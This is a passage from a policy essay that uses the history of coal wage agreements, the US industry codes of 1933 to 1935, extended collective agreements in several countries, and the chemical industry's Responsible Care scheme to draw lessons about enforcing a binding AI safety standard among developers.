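West Virginia would have gained ground even without a wage agreement. Between 1890 and 1894, when no interstate scale was in force, American coal output grew by about seven million tons, and five million of that came from the Virginias. The state had good coal and cheap labour. Freight rates also determined how far its coal could travel, and railways such as the Chesapeake and Ohio, which depended on hauling that coal, had reason to keep long-distance rates low. A cut of 20 cents a ton in freight would have helped a mine outside the agreement as much as the same cut in miners' pay.

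After the war the industry also had far more mines than it needed. An idle mine still costs its owner money, so the owner will accept any price that covers the cost of digging, which is mostly wages. Non-union operators could keep cutting wages to win orders, but union operators could not. Overcapacity would have closed many mines whatever the union did, but the fixed wage made closures more likely in union fields.

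The speed of the change after 1922 is the best evidence against the Jacksonville scale. Seams and distances did not change in three years, while the gap in wages widened. The figures exaggerate the shift, however, because some non-union miners joined the 1922 strike, and the share of capacity stopped in a strike is not the same as a share of output. The agreement had survived a slump in 1904, when miners voted for lower pay, but the Jacksonville scale fixed the members' costs for three years while their competitors' costs were falling. A long agreement on AI safety would carry the same risk if outsiders found ways to develop models more cheaply and the members had no procedure for revising the standard.

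### United Mine Workers v. Pennington

The union recovered in the 1930s, and in 1950 it signed a new national agreement with the large operators. Small companies now complained instead that members of the agreement were using it against weaker competitors.

The trustees of the union's welfare fund sued the partners of Phillips Brothers, a small coal company, for about $55,000 in unpaid contributions. The partners replied that the union and the large operators had conspired to drive small companies out of the industry, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965). They alleged that the large operators blamed the industry's troubles on overproduction and wanted fewer companies. Under the alleged deal, the union would let the large operators replace miners with machines and would demand the same rising wages from every company, whether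 or not it could pay. In return, the miners who kept their jobs would earn more.

Such a plan would have raised rivals' costs. Suppose a miner digs 20 tons a day with modern machinery and 8 tons without it. An extra $2 a day in wages adds 10 cents to the cost of a ton at the mechanised mine and 25 cents at the other.

A jury awarded the partners $90,000, which the law tripled, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. The Supreme Court overturned it and ordered a new trial, but rejected the union's claim that wage agreements are always exempt from antitrust law. The Court held that a union may agree on wages with a group of employers and then decide for itself to demand the same wages elsewhere, even if it suspects that some companies cannot afford them. But the union loses its exemption if it promises the first group that it will impose those wages on other employers.

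The Court also rejected the idea that an employer could refuse to sign unless the union imposed a similar contract on its competitors. It cited an earlier labour board decision against an employer that had sought a minimum participation clause, under which its contract would take effect only after five competitors had signed similar ones. The objection rested on each employer's legal duty to bargain with its own workers. AI developers have no such duty to one another, though antitrust law could still restrict their agreements.

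The Court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about lobbying. The union and the large companies had asked the government to set a high minimum wage for mines that supplied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The Court held that jointly petitioning officials does not violate antitrust law, even when the aim is to eliminate competitors. It did not decide whether the remaining evidence was enough to prove a conspiracy.

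At the second trial the judge found that the Phillips partners had not proved that the union and the large operators had agreed to destroy companies like theirs, according to CompFox's *Lewis v. Pennington*, a summary of the judgment. This was hard to prove because a union pursuing uniform wages for its own reasons would have made the same demands and closed the same mines. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit later recorded that it had affirmed the result in 1968 and that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case again. Other small operators had more success. In the Sixth Circuit's *South-East Coal Company v. Consolidation Coal Company*, the defendants were appealing against a jury verdict that had found both the union and a leading coal producer liable on a similar charge.

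## The American industry codes of 1933 to 1935

The coal operators never found a way to bind the mines of West Virginia, and their last agreement with the union expired in 1927. In 1933, Congress gave every American industry a way to bind companies that stayed outside an agreement. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 16 June, companies could write a "code of fair competition" for their industry. Once Roosevelt approved the code, it was law for every company in the industry, including those that had opposed it. Soft coal got its code that September.

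The Act let companies restrict competition among themselves in exchange for paying higher wages for shorter hours. Supporters blamed cut-throat competition for the Depression and hoped that better-paid workers would buy more. Phenomenal World (2024) calls the Act the most ambitious attempt up to then to raise demand by setting a floor on wages. Each employer was tempted to free ride on the others' higher wages, because its own workers would spend most of any extra pay on other companies' goods.

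### From draft to binding rule

A trade association applied to the President for approval of its code. It had to admit members on fair terms and be "truly representative" of its industry, and its code could not promote monopoly or oppress small companies. A new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), then held public hearings. The President could add conditions before approving the code, grant exemptions from it, and change or cancel it later.

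Companies that followed an approved code were exempt from antitrust law. Breaking a code was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500 for each day the violation continued. If an industry had no code and someone complained of abuses, the President could write one himself. He could also tax or limit imports that threatened to undermine a code, so the Act could affect some foreign companies too.

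The National Industrial Recovery Act didn't specify how large a majority of an industry a trade association needed to count as representative, or whether officials should measure that majority by number of companies or by output. Alexander (1997) argues in *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration* that reformers at the agency let majorities of small, high-cost companies impose codes on their larger rivals. Measuring by output might have given the larger companies a veto.

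A dissenter could object at the hearing or ask for an exemption. The National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* lists a refusal to exempt a company called Kaplan Brothers from the code for artificial flowers and feathers. But an order gave certain makers of upholstery fabrics more time to opt out of their code. A company could not normally escape a code by leaving the trade association. It could only break the code and, if the government prosecuted, argue in court that the law was invalid.

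According to *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008), the agency received more than 700 applications in the first six weeks and could not examine every clause. It eventually approved 765 codes and supplements. More than 400 of them made companies file their prices and announce changes in advance, which let competitors match a price cut at once. The steel code banned new blast furnaces, and the ice code forbade companies to lure away each other's workers.

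### The cotton textile code

Cotton manufacturers were the first to finish a code. It took effect on 17 July 1933 and limited the working week to 40 hours. It set a minimum weekly wage of $13 in the North and $12 in the South, and banned employing children under 16. Mills could run their machines for no more than two 40-hour shifts a week. According to a report from that month in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the code covered 77 per cent of the industry, and the government would license the rest and force them to accept it.

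Southern mills could face the larger increase in costs even though the southern wage was lower. The two mills below are invented.

| | Pay before the code | Hourly pay before | Minimum hourly pay under the code | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern mill | $10 for 50 hours | 20¢ | 30¢ | 50% |
| Northern mill | $12 for 48 hours | 25¢ | 32.5¢ | 30% |

The southern mill's advantage shrinks from 5 cents an hour to 2.5. A single national minimum of 32.5 cents would eliminate the advantage and raise the southern mill's wage by 63 per cent.

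The limit on machine time had a similar effect. If the southern mill had been running two 50-hour shifts, it would have to cut its machine time by a fifth, while a northern mill with one 48-hour shift could carry on as before. Massachusetts had restricted women to a 48-hour week since 1919, so its mill owners had good reason to want national limits. Southern owners also had a reason to accept them. The industry could make more cloth than it could sell at a profit, and a limit on machine time reduced output without requiring the mills to negotiate individual quotas.

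Roosevelt's initial approval of the code was to expire after four months unless he renewed it. According to *Executive Order 6206-A* (Roosevelt, 1933), the industry asked him to drop that condition and accepted others in return. The mills that represented the industry evidently thought the code worth keeping.

Workers had less reason to be pleased. TIME's *INDUSTRY* reported that Hugh Johnson, the former general who ran the National Recovery Administration (NRA), had suggested $14.40 for a 32-hour week as the standard for unskilled labour. That is 45 cents an hour, 50% more than the southern minimum. The industry also found the machine limit too strict for tyre yarns and fabrics, but the NRA refused its request for a further exemption. For other products the limit was too loose, and the NRA later ordered additional cuts in machine time for mills making bed sheeting and fine goods.

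Those cuts did not end the oversupply, and mills that stopped their machines for longer had less work to offer. In September 1934 textile workers began a general strike, which failed after three weeks. The North Carolina History Project's *National Recovery Administration* calls the code's effect on the state's textile industry "almost entirely bad". The account is hostile, and a depression would have brought short hours and labour disputes even without a code. But the code had let the mills restrict output together, and more than a year later they still had excess supply.

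### An emblem and a fine

Johnson did not want to rely on the courts to enforce the codes. Companies that complied could display a Blue Eagle in their windows and advertisements, and the government asked consumers to buy only from them. Johnson said that taking the emblem away was "more severe than any puny fine". When Henry Ford refused to sign the automobile code, newspapers called him unpatriotic, and the governors of Pennsylvania and Maine announced that their states would stop buying his cars.

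Formal enforcement was slow and began only when someone made a written complaint. A field officer then investigated and tried to persuade the company to comply. If that failed, the local director invited the owner in for a talk. Only the national director in Washington could take away the Blue Eagle, after a closed hearing. The agency's lawyers could then refer the case to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, since the agency could not impose a fine.

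By May 1935 the field offices had processed 155,102 complaints. Washington received 7,136 of these cases, and the agency's lawyers received 2,064. Only 564 reached a court, about one for every 275 complaints. Many complaints were unfounded and officials settled many others, but a company willing to ignore polite requests still had little to fear. The lawyers were cautious partly because they expected some judges to strike down the Act, and each defeat would have encouraged more violations.

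Taylor and Klein explain the breakdown with a simple condition. A company complies if

*θ*₁*B* + *θ*₂*F* ≥ *G* + *γ*

where *B* is the business it would lose without the Blue Eagle, *F* is the cost of a fine or prison sentence, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the chances it assigns to those penalties. On the other side, *G* is the extra profit from undercutting companies that obey the code, and *γ* is what it saves by not complying, mainly on wages. The legal penalty did not change between 1933 and 1935, and Taylor and Klein find no sign that actual enforcement weakened much. They argue that companies had overestimated the chance of punishment and gradually learned the truth.

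Taylor and Klein looked at 200 newspaper advertisements a week to measure how much companies valued the Blue Eagle emblem. Up to 44 per cent carried it in the autumn of 1933, about 22 per cent in January 1934, and only 5 per cent a year later. Individual companies dropped it from advertisements they otherwise left unchanged. In a monthly comparison of 66 industries, a ten-point rise in the share of advertisements with the emblem was associated with output growth that was 1.3 percentage points lower, as one would expect if companies were restricting production together. Complaints also rose as the emblem disappeared. Taylor and Klein admit that the cause may run the other way, because a collapsing code would make the Blue Eagle less valuable.

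Accounts from the time fit their explanation. David Mason, who helped run the lumber code, said most companies obeyed for months because they feared punishment. A few violators then escaped punishment and encouraged their neighbours to join them, and by June 1934 the code was practically dead. In Lincoln, Nebraska, the local compliance board estimated that only 30 per cent of companies obeyed their codes, although almost all displayed the Blue Eagle. The board resigned in protest after sending cases to Washington and hearing nothing. An emblem that most violators still display gives customers no reason to prefer one company over another. AI developers that advertise a common safety pledge would have the same problem if nobody could remove a company that broke it.

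### Rules written by high-cost companies

Alexander puts more weight on differences in costs. Her case study is the macaroni industry, where small, high-cost producers wanted a minimum price that larger ones did not want to follow. In an invented example of this conflict, one large company makes macaroni for 7 cents a pound, and four small ones make it for 9. The small companies outvote the large one and set a minimum price of 10 cents. At that price, the large company sells 100,000 pounds a week and each small one sells 20,000.

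| | Weekly profit at the code price of 10¢ | Weekly profit if the large company charges 9¢ |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | $3,000 | $4,000, on 200,000 pounds |
| Each small company | $200 | 0 |

The large company gains $1,000 a week by breaking the code. A small company has no such incentive, since at 9.5 cents it would have to sell twice as much macaroni to earn the same $200. The code costs the large company more than the four small ones gain, and customers pay the higher price. If votes had been weighted by output, the large company's 56 per cent would have blocked the code.

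With a fine of $500 for each of six working days, the large company obeys only if it thinks the chance of paying is more than a third. If that chance is one in 275, the expected fine is $11. The small companies' rule depended on someone else's willingness to enforce it. In the real macaroni industry, the head of the code authority pleaded with the government throughout 1934 to prosecute large violators. By January 1935 he was reporting that members no longer believed his assurances that it would do so.

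Alexander also used Census of Manufactures data to test the argument across industries. The census did not record how far costs differed within an industry, so she used the change in average plant size between 1929 and 1933 as a proxy. Industries with greater cost differences by this measure had smaller gains in profits and price margins between 1933 and 1935. The proxy is poor because plants may shrink in a depression for many reasons, and Alexander called the test very rough. The case study shows the mechanism more clearly.

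Weak enforcement and unequal costs explain different things about the codes' failure, though historians often combine them. Costs already differed in the summer of 1933, when most companies complied, so cost differences alone cannot explain why compliance collapsed the following spring. Nor can weak enforcement alone explain why some codes lasted longer than others, since enforcement was weak everywhere.

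The remedies differ too. Suppose a law imposed the original safety standard on developers A to E. D would still gain 20.5 by secretly breaking it. If D expected to be caught half the time, a fine of 41 would deter it, but if the chance were one in 275, the fine would have to be over 5,600. Better inspection would therefore make D much easier to deter, but it would not solve E's problem, because E loses 10 even when everyone obeys. E would keep seeking an exemption or a court ruling to overturn the law unless the others compensated it or gave it a cheaper way to comply, much as the cotton code gave southern mills a lower minimum wage.

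### Which provisions worked

Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, compared monthly output in 66 industries with the contents of their codes. Output growth was significantly lower while the codes were in force. Codes reduced output most when they restricted companies from adding capacity, gave them production quotas or made them report their data to a central board. Data filing, which helps companies discover cheating but doesn't punish it, stopped working after compliance broke down in spring 1934.

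*Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Schuldt and Taylor, 2018) found that industries with a trade association before 1933 had more success in cutting output or raising prices. It suggests that these associations could write better rules and monitor compliance. If that carries over to AI, the Frontier Model Forum may be more useful as preparation for a binding standard than its present lack of power suggests. However, the industries that formed associations may have been those that already found it easier to cooperate.

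Other studies found less evidence that the codes worked. Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, compared industries with and without codes and found no effect on the margin between price and cost, perhaps because many of the provisions were unenforceable. The economist Jason Taylor examined the programme industry by industry in *Deconstructing the Monolith* (2019). According to a review by Galambos (2019), in *Book Reviews*, Taylor found little evidence that companies sustained large output cuts or large price increases. Hausman (2021), in *Planning on the Potomac*, summarises the book as showing that the codes' effects peaked in autumn 1933 and winter 1934, and that compliance then declined.

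These findings conflict less than they seem to. A code could reduce output for several months but have little effect on margins measured over a longer period. Shorter working hours and higher wages could also reduce output without collusion on prices. Taylor's earlier result is useful for a safety agreement because it shows that limits on equipment and production did better than most other provisions. Both are fairly easy to observe, as a cap on compute might be, whereas an outsider would struggle to judge whether a developer had tested its model carefully.

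### The end in Schechter Poultry

The Supreme Court ended the codes on 27 May 1935 in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, when it overturned the convictions of a Brooklyn poultry company and its owners for breaking the New York live poultry code. The rules they were convicted of breaking included those on wages and hours and one against letting customers pick out individual chickens. The decision was unanimous and came three weeks before the Act was due to expire, as VCU Libraries' *The National Recovery Administration (1933-1935)* notes.

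The Court gave two main reasons. Congress had given the President its power to make laws without setting clear limits, and the Schechters' local sales were outside Congress's authority over trade between states. The Court also rejected the idea that Congress could let trade associations legislate for their industries because they understood those industries best. But in 1940, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a later coal law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, because a government commission supervised the boards and made the final decision. American law could probably give AI developers a similar role in drafting binding standards, though any exemption from antitrust law would be a separate question.

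The Schechter decision ended the codes in 1935, but it does not explain why so many companies were already ignoring them in 1934. The agency had tried a mass compliance drive that year. Winning the case would have given its lawyers one less reason for caution, but it would not have provided the inspectors or prosecutions that local boards had been asking for since 1933.

### What outlasted the codes

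Defenders of the codes point to their labour provisions. The average hourly wage rose from 35 to 43 cents in the Act's first year, and Taylor finds that the programme raised wages and shortened the working week in some industries even where it failed to control prices. In 1938, three years after Schechter, Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set a national minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, required overtime pay after 44 hours a week, a threshold that would later fall to 40, and banned most labour by children under 16 in producing goods for interstate trade.

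The 1938 Act strongly resembles the codes, but that doesn't prove the codes led to it. Economists, officials and many business leaders had favoured wage floors for decades before 1933. Galambos regrets that Taylor did not examine how far the experiment influenced later labour law. The Act also dropped much of what had made the codes attractive to companies, since it offered them no quotas, minimum prices or antitrust exemption in exchange for higher wages.

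The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 still gave industry a role. Committees with equal numbers of employers, workers and members of the public could recommend a higher minimum wage for an industry, up to 40 cents an hour, and a federal official decided whether to impose it. In 1939 this procedure produced a minimum of 32.5 cents for cotton textiles, the same as the 1933 code had required in the North, but now it applied in the South too. Opp Cotton Mills, an Alabama company, challenged the order and lost in the Supreme Court in 1941.

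## Labour agreements extended to employers who did not sign

The American industry codes ended in 1935, but many other countries still let private parties write rules on pay and working conditions for a whole sector. An employers' association and a trade union sign an agreement, and the government then extends it, making it binding on companies that never signed. An extension would have required the West Virginia coal mines to pay the agreed wage too.

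### From agreement to general rule

In Portugal before 2011, an employers' association and a union negotiated minimum pay for each occupation and job level. At first their agreement covered only union members who worked for companies in the association. Either side could then ask the labour ministry to extend it. The ministry estimated how many workers would get a raise, let other companies and unions object, and some months later issued an order covering everyone in the sector. *No Extension without Representation?* (Hijzen and Martins, 2020) reports that the ministry extended almost every agreement, although in 2009 only 11 per cent of workers belonged to a union and 25 per cent of companies to an employers' association.

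A company outside the association had to follow the agreement just as a dissenting member did, but it never had a vote. Most countries that extend agreements therefore test them before doing so.

| Country | What the test requires | What officials count |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, until 2014 | Companies bound by the agreement employ at least 50% of the workers it would cover, and extension is in the public interest | Employees |
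| Germany, since 2014 | Extension is in the public interest, normally because the agreement already prevails in its field | No fixed share, but mainly employees |
| Portugal, from 2012 | Companies in the association employ at least 50% of the sector's workforce | Employees |
| Portugal, alternative from 2014 | More than 30% of the association's members have fewer than 250 employees | Companies |
| Norway | Foreign workers have, or may come to have, worse terms than the agreement or local custom provides | Neither; the board wants evidence of undercutting |
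| Finland | The agreement is nationwide and representative, which usually means that member companies employ about half the field's workers | Employees |

Germany dropped its fixed threshold because companies had been leaving employers' associations, so fewer agreements could reach 50 per cent. Officials can now also take account of workers whose employers follow an agreement voluntarily. A committee of three employer and three union representatives still has to approve each extension, so either side can block one by voting together.

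In Portugal, most agreements fell well short of 50 per cent, and extensions recovered only slightly after the government reintroduced them in 2012. The alternative criterion of 2014 was far easier to meet, since ten companies in a sector of a thousand could pass it if four of the ten were small. In 2017 the government dropped the criteria.

In Norway, a board decides whether to extend an agreement based on what employers who did not sign are doing, regardless of how many companies signed. By 2015 it had extended agreements in eight fields, including construction, cleaning and freight transport.

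Counting employees favours large companies, just as weighted votes would favour A and B in the five-developer example. Counting companies instead would let C, D and E set a rule for A and B, as small macaroni makers did for large ones in the 1930s.

Any test based on a share also depends on who is counted in the total. South Africa has bargaining councils, permanent bodies in which employers and unions set terms for an industry in a given area. Under a new chief executive, the council for Cape Town's building industry registered many more companies and workers, but the employers' and workers' organisations that ran it recruited few of them. The council therefore became less representative, and the labour department refused to extend its agreement. If signatories employ 60 of 100 known workers and inspectors find another 40 at companies that did not sign, the signatories' share drops from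 60 to 43 per cent.

### The German postal minimum wage

Deutsche Post, Germany's former state postal monopoly, lost its last exclusive right to deliver letters on 1 January 2008. On the same day, minimum wages of €8.00 to €9.80 an hour took effect for companies that mainly delivered mail. The rates came from an agreement between the union ver.di and an employers' association that Deutsche Post dominated, according to Eurofound's *Court ruling abolishes minimum wages in postal services sector* (2010). Deutsche Post's competitors had formed their own association and agreed with another union on a minimum of €7.50 in western Germany and €6.50 in the east.

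The association led by Deutsche Post represented more than half the workers at companies that mainly delivered addressed mail. One very large employer could therefore supply the majority for an entire sector. The definition of the sector also helped the association reach a majority, because it left out companies that delivered mail as a sideline.

*Collective Wage Setting When Wages Are Generally Binding* (Haucap, Pauly and Wey, 2001) shows how an employers' association could use extension to raise rivals' costs. The association can push the binding wage up towards the "limit wage", at which new companies can no longer enter the market at a profit.

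In an invented example, each delivery company has 9 cents left from each letter to pay wages. The incumbent's postal workers deliver 150 letters an hour because they have mail for nearly every house, while an entrant's workers deliver 100. The incumbent can therefore pay up to €13.50 an hour and the entrant only €9. If a wage of €9.80 is binding on both, the entrant loses 80 cents on every hour worked and the incumbent still makes €3.70. The incumbent may agree to a higher wage than it needs to attract staff if that keeps the entrant out.

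Haucap and colleagues find that the union may prefer a wage above or below the limit wage, and that a strong union can therefore stop the association from raising the wage as far as the limit. Unions might, for instance, want entrants to survive because entrants also hire workers.

Dieter Hundt, president of Germany's main employers' confederation, called the postal minimum wage an illicit attempt to squeeze out competitors and said it had destroyed several thousand jobs. Ver.di replied that the minimum wage prevented unfair pressure on pay. A board member of the German trade union confederation argued that postal companies should compete on the quality of their service instead of on ever lower pay.

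Both sides could be right about the effect, since a floor that stops a company from paying €7.50 an hour prevents undercutting and also raises that company's costs. They disagreed about whether low pay was a fair way to compete. A labour court in Cologne weakened the competitors' case when it ruled that the union they had signed with lacked the capacity to make collective agreements. The job losses Hundt cited are also hard to attribute to the wage alone, since Germany went through a deep recession in the same period.

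In January 2010 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the competitors on a narrower ground, that the government had not given all the affected employers, workers and parties to other agreements enough opportunity to comment in writing before it issued the decree. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Deutsche Post had meant to harm anyone. Its ruling freed only the companies that had sued, and the others had to keep paying the minimum until the decree expired at the end of April. The companies that sued had waited two years for the ruling, and an AI developer in their position could win its case after the models affected by the rule had become obsolete.

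### What happened to employment in Portugal

A new Portuguese government suspended extensions without warning in June 2011. Because the ministry usually took months to process a request, it had already extended the agreements signed before late January, but in the following year it extended none of those signed between March and the change of government. Hijzen and Martins used this accident of timing to compare employment growth under 31 agreements signed in these two periods.

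They found that extension reduced employment growth between October 2010 and October 2011 by 5 percentage points or more. In one of their preferred estimates, which adjusts for each sector's earlier growth, the reduction was 12 points at companies outside the associations and 5 points at member companies. In another version, member companies gained jobs.

These effects are very large, and there are several reasons to doubt their size. Portugal was in a severe recession, when companies could least afford a higher wage bill. The sectors with extended agreements also had smaller companies and exported less than the others. Hijzen and Martins adjusted for these differences, but they had only 31 agreements to work with. Martins was Portugal's secretary of state for employment from 2011 to 2013 and shared responsibility for the policy he was evaluating.

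Part of the damage came from backdating, which the government could easily remove. Extensions were retroactive, so outside companies owed about six months of back pay when the order arrived. A company with 20 workers, each due a raise of €30 a month, would owe €3,600 at once. Backdating explains either about 40 per cent or all of the effect on outside companies, depending on the method. Portugal abolished it in 2012.

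Martins (2021), in *30,000 Minimum Wages*, studied the same country with monthly data and found a much smaller effect. Because the ministry issued extensions at different times, he could compare sectors before and after each one. Formal employment fell by 2 per cent on average, and the fall was about a quarter larger in small companies. Workers who kept their jobs got raises. Employment fell because companies hired less, though an earlier version of the paper also found that more companies closed. In that version, Martins checked the result against extensions that the government announced but never put into effect.

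Companies also hired more independent contractors, whom neither labour law nor the agreements covered. After an extension, the number of contractors and spending on them both rose by more than 1 per cent. Developers could avoid an extended safety standard in a similar way if it defined the covered activity too narrowly, for example by splitting a project among several companies or improving an older model that the standard did not cover.

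Hijzen and Martins found no clear sign that extensions did less harm where associations represented more of the workforce, which casts doubt on whether a 50 per cent test would protect outsiders. Their data included very few agreements above 50 per cent, so such a test might still help. They also suggest that market leaders may dominate the bargaining inside an association, leaving its smaller members with little influence. An association could then represent most of a sector and still negotiate in the interests of its largest companies.

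### Small companies in South Africa

Magruder (2012), in *High Unemployment Yet Few Small Firms*, asked whether extension helps explain why so few South Africans work in small companies despite very high unemployment. A bargaining council has authority only within a defined area, so he compared places inside that area with nearby places outside it. The data covered 329 districts and four industries (furniture, construction, retail, and hotels and restaurants) between 2000 and 2003. A council agreement reduced employment in its industry by 8 to 13 per cent, and small companies had the largest losses.

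Magruder explains this with a model in which the council's wage lies between the market wage and the higher wage that unions had already won at large companies. Small companies have to pay more, while large unionised ones pay less and expand. The wage data fit part of this account. Wages were about 8 to 16 per cent higher under an agreement after adjusting for workers' sex, education, race and experience, and most of the increase went to workers at small companies. The estimated loss of jobs changes little when he varies the weight given to nearby districts, but it loses statistical significance if he relies entirely on a radius of 50 miles.

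Many employers ignored the agreements. Flowerday, Rankin and Schöer (2017), in *Employment effects of bargaining council decisions*, found that the average employee earned 42 per cent less than the council's minimum, but that extending a new agreement still reduced employment. When enforcement is this weak, a company that obeys the rule has to compete against others that are bound by it but ignore it.

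### Evidence that extension does little harm

In *Collective bargaining and spillovers in local labor markets*, Bassier (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same country. He matched 11 years of wage agreements in 34 councils with data on individual workers. When an agreement sharply raised the required wage, covered companies raised pay by about 4 per cent. His estimates rule out large job losses. Inequality fell sharply within those companies but changed little across the country.

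Companies outside the agreements also raised pay, by about 3.5 per cent, if they often exchanged workers with covered companies, because their staff could now earn more elsewhere. If AI researchers preferred to work for developers that followed a safety standard, an outsider might adopt parts of it to keep them. It would have this incentive only while the researchers cared enough about safety to turn down a better-paid job.

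Bassier and Magruder disagree partly because they measured different things. Bassier studied raises at formal companies already under an agreement. Magruder compared places with and without one, so his figures also reflect businesses that never opened or stayed very small because of the agreement. An agreement could do little harm to the companies it covers and still discourage new ones. In AI, the number of new developers would therefore matter as much as what happens to existing ones.

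Extension also looks better in comparisons between countries. Research by Murtin and colleagues (2014), which Hijzen and Martins summarise, found no consistent link between unemployment and how far agreements reached beyond union members, though the harm appeared greater in countries with high taxes on labour. In the Netherlands, where the government applies strict criteria to each request, Hartog and colleagues (2002) found little effect. The OECD reported in 2018 that countries with well-coordinated sector bargaining tended to have higher employment and less wage inequality than countries where companies bargained alone. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Portuguese and South African studies, because the countries differ in many other ways and coordination is not the same as extension. Still, they suggest that the effects depend on how a country runs its system.

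### Can private parties make law for their competitors?

Even a harmless agreement raises the question of who had the right to impose it. In 1990 Ireland's Labour Court, a state body for industrial relations, registered an agreement on pay and conditions for electricians in construction. Under a 1946 act, registration bound every employer and worker in the trade, and the state could prosecute employers who broke the terms. A group of electrical contractors objected that they had to obey an agreement they had not signed, and that the employers' side had not represented their interests.

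In *McGowan v Labour Court* (2013) the Irish Supreme Court declared this part of the act invalid. Ireland's constitution gives parliament the sole power to make laws. The act let unions and employers that the Labour Court considered substantially representative set almost any terms of employment for a whole sector. Companies were therefore helping to write criminal law for their competitors. The requirement to be representative did not solve this problem, because it put hardly any limit on the terms they could set. The Supreme Court was also concerned about the burden on new employers entering the trade.

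The contractors welcomed the ruling, while the electricians' union said it removed workers' protection. In 2015 parliament created a replacement system. The Labour Court examines a sector and makes a recommendation, and a minister decides whether to turn it into an order. The statute lists what the Labour Court must consider, including competitiveness and employment. Electrical contractors challenged this system too. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the statute but struck down the order for electricians, because the Labour Court had not given adequate reasons for its recommendation.

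Irish law thus came to resemble the later American coal law, with a public body making the final decision. Under the Irish cases, that body must also explain its decision, so a regulator that adopted a standard drafted by AI developers would probably need to give its own reasons for doing so.

### Safeguards that could apply to a safety standard

A developer that did not sign has more reason to accept an extended safety standard than an employer has to accept an extended wage. The developer must test its models and also benefits from its rivals' tests, while the employer gets little in return for paying more. But extension would still leave a developer like E worse off, and the terms could favour the companies that wrote them, so the safeguards from labour law remain useful.

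A *representativeness test* would need a measure other than the number of employees, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. Compute is a better guide, and adding a count of companies would prevent the largest from deciding alone. The definition of the sector must not exclude likely opponents or include companies that would never have to comply. Norway's approach could be added for rules meant to stop unfair competition. The Norwegian board can act when undercutting is merely likely, which matters for AI because evidence of harm might come too late.

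*Public-interest review* is even more important for AI than for wages. In a wage agreement the union bargains against the employers, so its signature is some evidence that the terms do more than protect the employers' profits. Developers drafting a safety standard have no opposing party to bargain with, so a reviewer would have to ask whether each requirement reduces risk and whether a cheaper one would reduce it as much.

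*Exemptions* are harder to transfer to AI. South African councils can exempt a company from their terms, and an independent body hears appeals. Exempting a struggling employer from a wage increase mainly affects its own workers, but exempting a developer could put everyone at risk. Exempting E would reduce the five developers' combined gain by only 6, while exempting A would reduce it by 38, so exemptions should depend on the capability of a developer's models. A small company with a very capable model could get help with the cost of testing instead of an exemption.

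Many collective agreements in Finland let an employer and its staff agree on local departures from the general terms. For years, companies outside the employers' associations had to follow extended agreements but could not use many of these options. A law in force since January 2025 lets them bargain locally too. If members of an AI agreement may replace a required test with an equivalent one, non-members bound by the standard should have the same choice.

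Companies that did not sign an agreement also need notice and a hearing before it is extended to them. The German government lost the postal case because it skipped this step, and Portugal's backdated raises hurt companies that had not set cash aside. A new AI safety standard could apply only to models released after a stated date. That would leave existing models untested, so regulators might set a later deadline for the most capable ones.

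An *expiry date* requires the signatories to show again that they are representative and that the rule is still worth having. The German postal decree lasted 28 months, which would be a long time for a list of required AI tests. But with a fixed date, developers also know when the obligation will end, so a company with a finished model might wait a few weeks and release it untested. Norway reduces this problem by linking an extension to the underlying agreement. When the parties replace that agreement, they have a short period to request a new extension before the old one lapses.

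## Safety schemes in chemicals, nuclear power and garments

An extended wage agreement binds outsiders because a government enforces it. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies and clothing brands each set up safety schemes in response to a disaster, but no law forced their competitors to join. The schemes differed mainly in who checked the members' work and what happened to a member that neglected it.

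| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Garments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Gas leak at Bhopal, India, 1984 | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, 1979 | Collapse of Rana Plaza, Bangladesh, 2013 |
| Scheme | Responsible Care, 1989 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | Bangladesh Accord, 2013 |
| Who decided | Board of chemical executives | Board of utility executives | Committee with equal numbers of company and union seats |
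| Who paid | Members | Members, which passed most of the cost on to electricity customers | Brands paid for inspections, factories for repairs |
| Who checked | The members themselves, until 2005 | The institute's staff and engineers from other utilities | Independent engineers |
| Cost of a breach | Expulsion in theory, but never in practice | Disgrace among other chief executives and trouble with the insurer | Arbitration for a brand, lost orders for a factory |

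### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful company could not repair its reputation alone.

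The American chemical trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning, pollution and transport, but set no performance targets. The pollution code required a continuing reduction in waste, for example, but a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

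Members assessed themselves once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a consultant saw the individual scores. The association set no deadline until 1996, when it gave members three more years to put every practice in place and began naming the slowest members to a committee of its board. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone, and one board member described its approach as gentle, with no coercion behind it.

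The association had reasons to be lenient with the companies it was supposed to discipline. It depended on their dues, and a company that resigned would still benefit from its lobbying. Antitrust law also limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

### What members emitted

King and Lenox tested the scheme in 2000 with federal data on toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Members owned about a third of the plants.

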